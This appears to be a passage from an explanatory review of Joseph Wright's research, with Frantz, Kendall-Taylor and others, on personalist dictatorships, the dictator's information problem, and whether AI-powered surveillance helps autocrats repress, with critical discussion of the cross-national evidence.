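# Joseph Wright on how AI surveillance affects what dictators know and how they repress

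## Wright's earlier work on dictatorships and one-man rule

Joseph Wright is a political scientist who studies why some dictatorships last and others fall. He is a professor of political science at Penn State and co-director of its Global and International Studies program (Penn State, *Joseph Wright*). He has done much of his work with Barbara Geddes of UCLA, Erica Frantz of Michigan State University and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In 2020 he, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor turned to digital repression, meaning the use of the internet, social media and AI to repress citizens and keep political control. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020) argues, among other things, that such tools can show a ruler what his citizens think. That argument draws on older research about what dictators know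 and on data that Wright and his coauthors had spent years collecting.

The best known of these collections is the Autocratic Regimes Data Set, which Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) made available to other scholars in *New Data Set*. It covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people, and records when each regime began, how it ended and how violent the ending was. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences the choice of leaders and their policies. Iran therefore had two autocratic regimes between 1925 and 2010, the monarchy of the two Pahlavi shahs and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979. The clerical state remained the same regime when Khamenei succeeded Khomeini as Supreme Leader.

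Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Geddes and colleagues estimate that researchers who count every leadership change as a regime collapse will understate the stability of autocracies by about half.

### The information problem

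Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, starts from the premise that no amount of force or money lets a ruler find out whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. People who fear punishment hide their views, and the ruler's resulting ignorance is the information problem. Wintrobe derived the dictator's dilemma from this problem. The more a ruler represses, the less he can trust the loyalty he sees, so he has more reason to be afraid as his power grows.

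The economist Timur Kuran looked at the same silence from the citizens' side in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak, which he calls preference falsification. Their silence in turn keeps the opposition looking weak. Then some minor event makes it look slightly larger, a few people speak up, others find it safer to join them, and a government that seemed secure loses its support in days. Hardly anyone foresees the collapse, because people had kept their discontent private.

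*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the usual example, Nicolae Ceauşescu's last speech. In late 1989 the Romanian Communist leader spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in Timişoara. Party officials had hastily assembled a crowd, but people jeered him in the same square where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. The video of the event shows his shock. He and his wife were dead within four days.

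Does it follow that repression makes a ruler less secure? Gehlbach and colleagues think Wintrobe's conclusion holds only some of the time, because repression does two things at once. It hides discontent, and it also makes discontent cheaper to crush. They work this out in a small game between a ruler and an opposition. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither side knows which; both start from the same probability *p* that he is popular. Then both see a public signal, such as a crowd's reaction. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular ruler gets them with probability *q*, and *q* rises with the repressiveness of the regime. The probability that a ruler who hears cheers really is popular is then

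*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose that *p* is 0.4. In a mild regime, where only one unpopular ruler in ten would hear cheers, cheering raises this probability to 87 percent. In a harsh regime, where nine in ten would hear them, it raises the probability to only 43 percent, so the ruler learns almost nothing from the crowd.

Next the ruler decides whether to mobilize his security forces, which is less of a burden in a more repressive regime, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. He loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilized and faces a challenge. In a mild regime both sides believe the cheers, so the opposition stays at home and the ruler has no dilemma. In a very harsh regime nobody believes them, but mobilizing is so easy that the ruler always does it, even when there is no threat. He is at risk only between these extremes, and only if his popularity was doubtful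 to begin with. He does not mobilize because he bets that his support is real, and the opposition challenges him because it bets otherwise. On this reading, Ceauşescu fell because he wrongly bet that his support was real.

So Wintrobe's claim is too strong as a general rule, though ignorance still hurts the ruler, who either mobilizes when he does not need to or misses a real threat. In the basic version of the model, the ruler and the opposition are also equally ignorant. A ruler who could learn privately what people think would avoid both mistakes, and Wright and his coauthors later saw this possibility in AI.

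Wright and his coauthors use "dictator's dilemma" in Wintrobe's sense, but some writers use it for a different trade-off. In *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, Feldstein uses it for the difficulty of benefiting economically and politically from a digital society without giving up political control. Thailand's government, for instance, readily blocks websites but does not shut down the internet, because a shutdown would hurt an economy that relies on it and alienate the middle class.

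### Personalism and the security forces

Personalism is the degree to which one leader, rather than a party or an army, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Geddes's original 1999 classification treated it as a type of dictatorship, alongside dominant-party and military rule. Because each regime kept the same label throughout its life, the classification could not show a ruler gaining power from year to year. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright used historical data on dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate dimensions, each of which can rise and fall over time. He found that existing typologies had no equivalent of the changing personalism score.

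*Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) lists five observable indicators for the part of the score that concerns coercion: whether the ruler has created paramilitary forces loyal to himself, controls the security apparatus directly, decides who gets high military office, promotes officers for personal loyalty, and has purged others for lacking it. A statistical model combines all five to place the ruler on a scale, so no single indicator determines his score. A parallel score covers the ruling party, using indicators such as whether the leader founded it and whether he picks its executive committee. The two scores correlate only weakly, at 0.32, so a ruler who controls his party may still have to bargain with his generals.

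By the older classification into types, one-man rule has spread. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted in Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright put personalist regimes at 23 percent of all dictatorships in 1988 and 40 percent "today". But an extract on the CNAS website (2021) dates the 40 percent figure to 2010, when the data on regime type end.

Rulers want personal control of the security forces because security elites, the senior officers of the army, police and intelligence services, can save a ruler or remove him. In 1958, for example, Iraq's monarchy mobilized troops to support King Hussein of Jordan, who feared that a revolt in Lebanon might spread to his country. The troops marched on Baghdad instead and overthrew the dynasty, and the king and the regent were killed. Chin and colleagues call this a moral hazard problem, since any soldier whom a ruler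 arms against the public could turn on him.

Coup-proofing covers measures that make it hard for officers to act together against the ruler. A common measure is to create a second armed force, outside the regular military hierarchy, that would fight plotters in the army. In personalization, the process by which a ruler increases his personal hold, he goes further and gives senior command posts to relatives, clansmen and members of his own ethnic group.

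Chin and colleagues expect a ruler with loyal units to gain in two ways. Officers who know that some units will stand by him are less likely to attempt a coup, so he can strengthen his forces with less risk. Loyalists also have poor prospects under any successor, which makes them more likely to fire on a crowd when other officers might change sides. After the Gulf War, with Shia and Kurdish uprisings under way and the United States calling for a coup, Saddam Hussein built a Special Republican Guard under his younger son Qusay and filled it with Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and kin from Tikrit. His regime survived repeated uprisings in the 1990s and fell only when the United States invaded in 2003.

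The method can worsen the information problem, because officers chosen for loyalty may be bad at their jobs, including gathering intelligence. Chin and colleagues cite the political scientist Lisa Blaydes, whose study of Saddam's Iraq found that his security services had trouble collecting information. They connect such failures with indiscriminate repression, in which a regime punishes whole groups because its police cannot identify the actual opponents. Personalization can also provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, since officers who are about to lose their posts have a reason to move first.

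### How dictatorships fall

For most of the period since 1945, dictators had most to fear from their own officers. Frantz and colleagues extended the Autocratic Regimes Data Set to 2017 and counted how regimes ended. Coups brought down roughly a third of the 198 regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests brought down 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9 percent of collapses and protests for 23 percent, which tied protests with elections as the most common way for a dictatorship to end. Many of those elections came amid mass protest, as in Egypt in 2012, and Frantz and colleagues conclude that protest is now the main threat to dictators.

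That conclusion is reasonable, but the figures are shares of collapses, so they don't measure how likely a dictatorship was to fall to a coup or to protest. The share of coups fell by about 24 percentage points while the share of protests rose by 7, so the decline of coups explains more of the reversal than any rise in successful uprisings. Protests are common, but most dictatorships survive them. Frantz and colleagues report that 60 percent of dictatorships faced at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more between 2000 and 2017.

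The shift changes what a ruler needs to know. Only a few officers could mount a coup, so he can learn their names, choose them, pay them and have them watch one another. An uprising can start among people nobody in the government has heard of, over a grievance that, if Kuran is right, they have deliberately kept to themselves. To prevent one, the ruler needs information that coup-proofing does not provide. He has to learn which complaints are spreading, and where, while there is still time to make concessions, co-opt people (buy their support or acquiescence with benefits) or arrest a few organizers.

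### What personalization does to repression and protest

Two studies that Wright coauthored test how one-man rule affects the way dictatorships treat their citizens. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared patterns of repression with the graded measure of personalism instead of fixed regime types. They found that personalization increases repression and so reduces respect for human rights, and they expect dictatorships to become more repressive as personalism spreads. Wintrobe's logic implies that these rulers should also become less well informed, because they frighten more people.

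Chin and colleagues studied how personalized security forces affect the risk of mass uprisings, which they define as mainly nonviolent campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. Their sample covers the world's dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. A new uprising began in only 3.8 percent of the years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60 percent of regimes never faced one. The statistical models account for lasting differences between regimes, so in effect they compare each regime with itself at times when the ruler had more or less personal control over the security forces. An increase of one standard deviation in security personalization (a typical step up the scale) lowers the yearly risk of an uprising by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which is between a third and a half of the 3.8 percent base rate.

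Chin and colleagues argue that loyal security forces break up small protests before they can grow, and that the prospect of facing such forces deters people from protesting. Their example is Turkmenistan, where President Saparmurat Niyazov purged the Soviet-era security elite and gave key posts to members of his own clan. In 1995, his police dispersed protests of a few hundred people before they could spread.

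Across 181 uprisings in 81 countries, Chin and colleagues found that repression rose more in the first year, relative to the three years before, where the ruler had personalized his forces. The effect is strong at the start and fades to roughly nothing by the fifth year of a campaign. Democracy also becomes less likely where forces are personalized. The sample contains 103 transitions to democracy, a yearly chance of about 2 percent. In the main models, a one-standard-deviation increase in personalization lowers that chance by 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points, which would eliminate it entirely. Two more flexible models give more believable reductions of 1.4 points and just under 1 point.

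These data are observational, and a ruler who expects trouble may promote loyalists in response. Chin and colleagues guard against this problem by scoring each ruler on January 1, before the year's protests, and by testing 40 other possible explanations, none of which removes the effect on uprisings. They also cite a conflicting 2020 study by the political scientist Grundholm, who concluded that personalist dictators are more likely to lose power once protest breaks out. The two results may be compatible, since Chin and colleagues also find that defections from the security forces during an uprising are more common under personalization. Favored units stay loyal while neglected ones seek to defect, as happened in Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011. A personalist ruler would then face fewer uprisings than other dictators, but each one he failed to foresee would be more dangerous to him.

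## The argument that AI surveillance helps dictators

Wright and his coauthors made this argument in two works in early 2020. *The Digital Dictators*, by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, is a *Foreign Affairs* essay for general readers, and the working paper by Frantz and colleagues gives the reasoning in more detail. Both also cover censorship, propaganda and internet shutdowns, but they single out AI-powered surveillance as the most significant change. It should help a ruler learn what people think, find his opponents, manage with fewer agents, watch his own officials and frighten citizens into policing themselves.

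### What the ruler learns

Frantz and colleagues argue briefly in the working paper that digital tools can ease the information problem by letting a government find a source of discontent and respond to it, if only cosmetically, before it becomes more threatening. They cite a 2017 study by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, which found that the Chinese government uses digital tools to anticipate events that might become focal points for unrest and represses in advance. Some local officials in China also run online polls to find out what citizens want.

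The argument was partly a forecast. Frantz and colleagues conceded in 2020 that digital autocracies might not yet be able to use all the data they collected, but they expected advances in data analysis to help these regimes gauge the public mood better.

The claim about self-censorship is hard to reconcile with it. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argue that once citizens assume software is reading their messages and tracking their movements, they change their behavior without the regime having to use force. This gives the ruler more control but less information, because people who are careful about what they type hide their views just as people who fear informers do. Neither the essay nor the working paper addresses this conflict.

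How much it matters depends on the kind of data. Anyone can tone down a public post, but bank statements, medical records and phone locations are harder to disguise. But those records show what people do, and a ruler has to guess from them what people think.

### Finding opponents with fewer agents

The case that AI helps dictators target repression is stronger. According to Frantz and colleagues, the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to search tax, bank, criminal and medical records for signs of dissent. A ruler who can pick out a likely organizer can arrest that person and leave the neighborhood alone. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues say this reduces the need for indiscriminate repression, which can provoke a popular backlash and defections among the elite.

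Their working paper gives the example of Egypt. According to press reports from 2019, the government of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi put software on dissidents' phones that gave it their files, emails, locations and contacts. It then used this information to decide who was most threatening, and arrested at least 33 opposition figures.

To support the claim about manpower, the authors compare modern surveillance with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. By some accounts the Stasi had one spy for every 66 citizens, and the regime had to train these people and cultivate their loyalty. The figure is uncertain, because one in 66 would be about 240,000 people in a country of 16 million, but the essay also reports almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants. On any of these counts, few dictatorships could match the Stasi. The ratio was 1 to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's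 Iraq and 1 to 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré.

A government in that position can now buy the technology and train a small group of officials to use it, often with Chinese help. By the time the essay appeared, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and Israeli, Italian and American firms were selling such tools too.

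Later writers agree that AI makes surveillance easier to sustain, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of doing so on a large scale. But Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that China's control still relies on a dense network of people, including neighborhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. They expect ready-made surveillance packages to matter most in countries that never had such a network. The saving in labor is therefore clearest for governments that previously watched very little, and it is less clear that software can replace a human network like the Stasi where one exists.

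Rulers can also use the same tools to watch officials. China's censors often leave up posts about local corruption on Weibo, a Twitter-like platform, because Beijing can learn from them how its local officials are performing. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues introduce this example with a remark about coups and high-level defections, but the example does not really support the remark. People complain online when officials take bribes, but officers planning a coup give them nothing to post about. A ruler would have to catch the officers by tapping their phones or tracking their meetings, and Kendall-Taylor and colleagues give no case of a ruler catching plotters this way with digital tools.

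### Less violence or more

Frantz and colleagues sort repression by how visible it is. High-intensity repression is easily observed state violence, such as the killing of hundreds of demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Low-intensity repression means quieter methods, such as surveillance, short detentions and the defamation suits that Singapore's government has used to bankrupt its opponents. They count digital repression as low-intensity and derive two rival predictions about whether it should make a dictatorship more or less violent if surveillance works as Wright and his coauthors think.

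According to the substitution argument, surveillance reduces violence. Rulers mostly use violence against people who have already mobilized, and doing so is politically risky. Protesters may respond with more protest, and the security forces may not do what the ruler wants, a problem known as "agency loss". If surveillance stops a movement from forming, the ruler avoids both risks.

According to the complement argument, surveillance increases violence because it makes violence easier to target. Backlash and agency loss are more likely when troops attack people at random than when they go after the most dangerous dissidents. A ruler who knows who those dissidents are can torture or kill them with less political risk, so he may do it more often. Even censorship can help him find them. China's internet firewall makes forbidden information hard to get, so people who make the effort reveal something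 about themselves. Frantz and colleagues also cite Gohdes (2020), who found more targeted repression in Syria where the government could monitor the internet, and more indiscriminate repression where it could not. Xu (2020) likewise expects targeted repression to rise as digital surveillance advances.

Both arguments can be right about the same country. Surveillance could prevent a massacre of protesters while leading to the torture of more people, and the effect on total violence would depend on which change was larger. Wright and his coauthors tested the arguments' predictions against cross-national data and concluded that the complement argument fits the data better.

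### Whether rulers need their security elites less

Several of these claims are relevant to how much a dictator depends on his security elites. A regime that uses software has fewer cadres to keep loyal, can watch the officials it keeps, and risks less agency loss when it aims violence precisely. However, Wright and his coauthors do not say that AI lets a ruler do without his generals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, comes much closer to that conclusion. It describes two ways security forces restrain a government. If the government antagonizes them, or does too much harm to the people they come from, they can overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of the security apparatus, including some military units.

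Surveillance software replaces people who listen to calls, open letters and inform on their neighbors, but people still have to make arrests, guard prisons and, if necessary, fire on crowds. The officers who command them are the ones who can remove a ruler. If the complement argument is right, the ruler will have more of this work for them to do. He may also have to worry about a new group, the few officials who run the system, because they would know a great deal about everyone else in the government.

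In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) argues that the AI industry could change a ruler's relations with his elites in a different way, because new sources of wealth let a leader bring in new allies and weaken established ones. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. People whose success depends on the leader could become an alternative base of support for him, though Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this goes.

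Kaire argues that dictators who open up their economies often repress outsiders to reassure powerful insiders, who fear losing influence. His theory implies that an AI boom that weakened insiders would remove one motive for repression, because the ruler would no longer need to reassure them. But Frantz and colleagues find that personalization increases repression, which suggests that other motives would make up for the lost one, and technology executives don't command troops in any case.

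Wright discussed security forces again in late 2025, in *Prof. Wright*, an interview with Selcuk Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies. He spoke about the United States under Donald Trump and did not discuss AI surveillance. He called the personalization of the security forces "the single most damaging thing that can happen to a country". He described the immigration agency ICE as a militarized internal security force that appears to break the law on the president's behalf, and he feared that Trump might use it to seize ballot boxes or shoot protesters.

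Wright also explained why the administration had not come close to detaining the millions of people it wanted to. Local police provide most internal security in the United States, and they work for local politicians. In Chicago those politicians are Democrats, and the police have mostly not worked alongside ICE. On his account, the government lacked control over enough armed officers, and better information about whom to detain would not have solved that.

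### The problem of false alarms

Frantz and colleagues write that digital surveillance achieves what older repression did "without the collateral damage". Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think no system that tries to predict who in a whole population is a threat can avoid that damage. Such a system estimates probabilities, so somebody has to set a threshold above which a person counts as risky. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also flags more harmless people as threats, and raising it does the reverse. They think better engineering shifts this trade-off without removing it.

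The trade-off is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose a population of 1,000,000 contains 100 opponents, and a system classifies both opponents and harmless people correctly 99 percent of the time. It flags 99 of the opponents, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people, so only about one in a hundred flagged people is an opponent. The table compares this system with two others, whose error rates are invented for illustration.

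| System | Opponents found | Opponents missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99 percent of the time | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1 percent |
| Same system with a stricter threshold | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7 percent |
| Better system, with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless people | 99 | 1 | about 10 | 91 percent |

If the police arrested everyone flagged by the 99 percent accurate system, they would again be repressing people indiscriminately and risk the backlash that targeting was meant to avoid. If they checked each case by hand, they would again need a large staff. In a country of 16 million, the size of East Germany, the same system would produce about 160,000 false alarms, more than one for every regular employee of the Stasi.

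A ruler can reduce this problem by having the flagged people watched instead of arrested, or by running a second check on them. If the second check were also right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would clear all but about 100 of the 9,999 people wrongly flagged and still flag 98 of the 99 opponents. But the two checks would probably share some mistakes, because a person whose reading habits or friendships look suspicious to one system will often look suspicious to another.

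The number of false alarms depends on the system's error rate as well as on how rare opponents are, and the error rate can fall. In the example, opponents would make up half of the flagged people if the system wrongly flagged about one harmless person in 10,000 instead of one in 100. In the last row of the table, the error rate is lower still, and false alarms no longer swamp the correct ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but that arithmetic shows only that a system must be very accurate, not that no system can be accurate enough.

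Kuran's account of sudden uprisings gives a better reason to doubt that prediction will become so accurate. In his account, many people join only because others already have. Some of them could not have said in advance what they would do, and it's hard to see how software could work it out from their records.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe two problems unrelated to rarity. First, people adapt to surveillance by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person, so a model trained on last month's behavior predicts this month's poorly. Second, officials distort the data, suppressing bad reports when the leadership wants stability and inflating the number of threats when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how reliable the systems are. More accurate software might detect some of this, but it can't recover a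 conversation that nobody recorded or a report that an official never filed.

These objections are stronger against some parts of the 2020 argument than others. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm who or where he is, and that it can filter predictable content and sort leads for human analysts. Egypt's government, for example, already knew that the people whose phones it hacked were dissidents. The objections are strongest against using AI to find unknown opponents among millions of people, which is what a ruler who fears a mass uprising needs to do.

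False alarms barely weaken the claim about public sentiment, because a ruler who wants to know how many people are angry doesn't have to identify them. Suppose that 10 percent of citizens are discontented and say so online, and that software misreads 1 percent of posts in either direction. It would report 10.8 percent, which is close to the true figure. If half of the discontented kept quiet or posted praise, it would report 5.9 percent, and even perfect software would report 5 percent. Self-censorship and doctored data therefore weaken the claim that AI solves the information problem more than false alarms do.

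Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "panopticon bluff" for a regime making its surveillance look better than it is. People then censor themselves even where nobody is watching. The ruler gets more obedience than his actual surveillance could produce, but people's feigned loyalty misleads him about how much discontent there is. Fear can also turn to anger once people see the system make obvious mistakes.

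### How citizens and the opposition respond

In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong models citizens who respond strategically to surveillance. The government in the model has to decide whether to repress without knowing how good or bad people think conditions are. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear. But the government also learns about their grievances through surveillance, so dissent becomes a way of getting its attention. If citizens share some public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and lead to more dissent. Their coordination distorts what the government learns, and the expected level of repression falls.

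Evidence from Communist Poland suggests that surveillance can coincide with more protest. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) used formerly secret records and found that communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organize protests, though they engaged in less sabotage. People might resent human officers in a way that they would not resent software they never notice.

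Gehlbach and colleagues conclude from their model that the dictator's dilemma is substantially a problem of what the opposition believes, because the opposition challenges the ruler when it doubts that his public support is sincere. Secret surveillance does not remove this doubt. A ruler who learned from it that he was popular could still face a challenge, though it would fail. If he learned that he was unpopular, he could mobilize in time, but he might also be tempted to save the expense of mobilizing and hope that his opponents mistook his inaction for confidence.

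A dictator who wants to deter a challenge without mobilizing needs evidence of support that his opponents will believe. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that he can get it from elections that he manipulates but could still lose. When he wins, the opposition stays home, even though he sometimes wins by fraud. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, they add that managing information this way can allow a ruler to repress more.

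## What cross-national statistics show

Wright and his coauthors tested parts of their argument on data from the world's dictatorships. Their scores for digital repression come from the Digital Society Project, a branch of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which asks experts on each country to rate what its government does. In the working paper, Frantz and colleagues combined six of these ratings into one index:

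- how much political content the government deletes or filters on social media
- how comprehensively it monitors political content there
- how often it shuts down access to social media platforms
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks political information online
- how widely people use social media platforms that the government or its agents wholly control

The ratings are closely correlated, giving the index a reliability of 0.943 out of a maximum of 1. A second index measures digital capacity, meaning whether the government has the staff and technology to shut down or filter the internet, regulate online content and defend against cyberattacks. By including both indexes in a statistical model, Frantz and colleagues can separate what a government does from what it can do. The tests cover 2001 to 2017, and those on protest use 960 yearly observations of 88 regimes.

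None of the six items measures AI. Only the monitoring item concerns surveillance, and a government could score high on it by paying thousands of people to read posts. A high score doesn't require advanced technology either. China's average is lower than those of South Sudan and of Tunisia before its 2011 revolution. Frantz and colleagues point out that a government needs little capacity to shut down the internet, which is why Eritrea and Tajikistan repress more online than their technical means would suggest. The results therefore apply to AI surveillance only to the extent that it works like these older methods.

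It is also unclear how accurate the ratings are, partly because experts can't rate surveillance that nobody has discovered. When Frantz and colleagues compared their index with two outside counts of internet shutdowns, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.25. They suggest these are low because the counts include many local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts rate the country as a whole. The two counts also barely correlate with each other, so their weak match with the index doesn't show which source is wrong.

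### Protest

Dictatorships in the sample faced at least one anti-government protest in 58 percent of years. In the main model, a one-unit rise in the digital repression index lowers the chance of protest the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points (Frantz and colleagues write "percent"), from 58 percent to about 53. One unit is a large change, slightly more than the index's standard deviation across the sample (0.82).

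They also report that the amount of protest falls by 6 to 10 percent on a compressed scale, the square root of the logarithm of the count plus one. They use this scale because a few countries have enormous numbers of protests. Converted back to a count, their average estimate implies that a dictatorship with ten protests a year would have about eight.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. All the estimates are negative, though a few are not statistically significant by the usual standard. When ordinary linear models replace the main method, the estimate grows to 13 percentage points if the model pools all regimes and to 35 if it follows each regime over time. Frantz and colleagues write in the appendix that if their alternative models bracket the true effect, it lies between roughly 10 and 30 points, a range that excludes their headline figure.

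To help determine whether digital repression causes the fall in protest, Frantz and colleagues use the previous year's repression score, because experts rate a whole year at once and know how it ended. Tunisia's score, for example, dropped sharply in 2011 after protesters overthrew President Ben Ali. Without the lag, that drop could look like a cause of the uprising rather than its result.

A lag can't rule out a third factor, however. If a government jails its opponents and blocks their websites in the same year, protest may fall the next year because of the arrests. Frantz and colleagues tried adding 20 other variables, one at a time, including two measures of state violence. In the models that follow each regime over time, the effect lost significance only when they added judicial independence or trade. The lag also doesn't remove hindsight from the experts' scores. The first version of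 the data dates from 2019 and goes back to 2000, so an expert who remembers a regime as firmly in control may give it high scores for years when it did little online. Averaging several experts' scores reduces individual errors but doesn't correct a mistaken impression they all share.

The evidence from Cambodia, Frantz and colleagues' main example, has similar problems. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. One internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook, and officials in one province closed internet cafés. The government later set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and passed a law giving itself broad powers over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force, and by Frantz and colleagues' account the movement was fading by July 2014, before the Cyber War Team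 or the law existed.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that rulers learned anything. Most items in the index describe ways to stop citizens from communicating. A government that blocks Facebook can prevent a protest without knowing who would have come or why they were angry. The protest result is therefore much stronger evidence that digital tools suppress dissent than that they ease the information problem.

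### Violence

Frantz and colleagues tested the substitution and complement arguments by checking whether physical violence rose in the same years as digital repression. They measured violence with V-Dem's physical violence index, which combines ratings of torture and political killings by the government. Violence did rise in the same years, and the result held when they left out civil wars and the years in which regimes collapsed. This is evidence against substitution, at least in the short run.

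A rise in digital repression predicts a rise in violence the following year, but not the other way around. This makes it less likely that governments simply add censorship after a massacre. But a government planning a crackdown may cut communications first, in which case the plan would explain both the digital repression and the violence.

Another worry is that V-Dem supplies both scores, so a general impression that a government has become harsher could raise them together. Frantz and colleagues repeated the test with a measure by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, which draws on a wider set of human rights sources, and again found a positive relationship. However, the size of the effect varies widely between measures, and yearly changes in violence are barely correlated between the V-Dem and Fariss measures, at only 0.05.

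The violence index does not separate targeted from indiscriminate repression. A year in which police torture a hundred organizers could get the same score as a year in which soldiers shoot a hundred bystanders. The data therefore can't show that dictatorships are aiming violence better, though Frantz and colleagues, like Kendall-Taylor and colleagues in the essay, take the rise in violence as a sign of this. More violence fits the complement argument, but one would also expect it if the regime had become more brutal toward everyone. A researcher needs to know who the victims were to distinguish between these explanations.

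The index also leaves out imprisonment, although Frantz and colleagues mention it when they summarize the result. The 33 arrests in their Egyptian example would not raise the violence score unless the police tortured or killed those arrested.

### Survival

In their third test, Frantz and colleagues examined whether digital repression keeps dictatorships in power. Their data include 35 collapses, which amounts to a yearly risk of about 3.7 percent. When they compared regimes with one another, a digital repression score one unit higher was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. When they followed each regime over time, the estimated difference shrank to 0.4 points and was not statistically significant.

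The two comparisons can disagree because regimes differ in many ways. If, for example, oil-rich monarchies censor heavily and also last a long time because they can afford to buy support, comparing them with poorer regimes would make censorship look useful even if it did nothing. Following one regime over time avoids this problem because traits like oil wealth and monarchy stay the same from one year to the next. But it leaves much less evidence, since less than a fifth of the variation in the index occurs within regimes and a regime can collapse only once. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 1.2 points to a small increase, so the test doesn't prove that digital repression is useless either.

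Even the comparison between regimes is uncertain. Two more conventional methods give no significant effect, and Frantz and colleagues mark the 1.3-point estimate as significant in a table but call it insignificant in the text. In the same models, digital capacity is associated with a larger reduction in risk, by 2 points between regimes and 0.9 points within them, and both estimates are significant. This may be because capable states last longer and also happen to be good at controlling the internet.

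The protest result gives little reason to expect a large effect on survival, because protests caused less than a quarter of the collapses. The headline estimate is that digital repression reduces the chance of a protest by about 8 percent of its usual level. If it reduced successful uprisings by the same proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would fall only from 3.7 percent to about 3.6 percent, far too little to detect with 35 collapses.

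The test is also weak evidence about a ruler's safety from his own elites, because Frantz and colleagues counted the collapse of regimes. A dictator whose generals replaced him but kept the regime would not count as a failure. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) criticize research on digital repression for focusing mostly on the public, although insiders oust most authoritarian leaders.

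### The claim that digital autocracies last longer

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that digital autocracies have grown "far more durable" than both earlier dictatorships and less technologically skilled ones. The working paper, which came out at almost the same time, has more trustworthy wording: its abstract describes the evidence on durability as "relatively small and statistically insignificant".

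The essay relies partly on a simpler comparison. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had higher average levels of digital repression. But this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups, such as the survivors' greater digital capacity.

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also note that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then. Technology can't explain most of this increase. The data end in 2017, when a regime founded in 2000 would have been only 17 years old, so a typical length of 25 years has to include years before 2000. China's regime dates from 1949 and Saudi Arabia's from 1927, so both had survived for decades before their rulers could censor the internet.

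Two of the three authors, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, had already explained the trend differently in *Mimicking Democracy to Prolong Autocracies* (2014). They argued that dictatorships were lasting longer because they had become better at manipulating elections, legislatures and legal opposition parties. According to their figures, quoted in the blog post *The Durability of Museveni’s Uganda*, the average regime lasted 12 years between 1946 and 1989 and 20 years after the Cold War. Much of the increase therefore began before AI surveillance could have mattered.

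This explanation has some independent support. Wig, Nygård and Knutsen (2017), in *You’d think dictators would avoid elections. Here’s why they don’t*, studied 389 elections in 259 dictatorships and found that elections can prolong a dictatorship in the long term, though they are very risky for the ruler in the short term. Technology may also have contributed, but neither the essay nor the working paper separates its effect from that of elections.

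### Digital repression and personalism in democracies

Wright and his coauthors next looked at whether digital tools help leaders of democracies concentrate power. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2021), a report for the foundation Luminate, scored elected leaders on ten items. Eight of them concern the leader's career before taking office, such as whether he founded his own party. The other two are how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays the leader as extraordinary.

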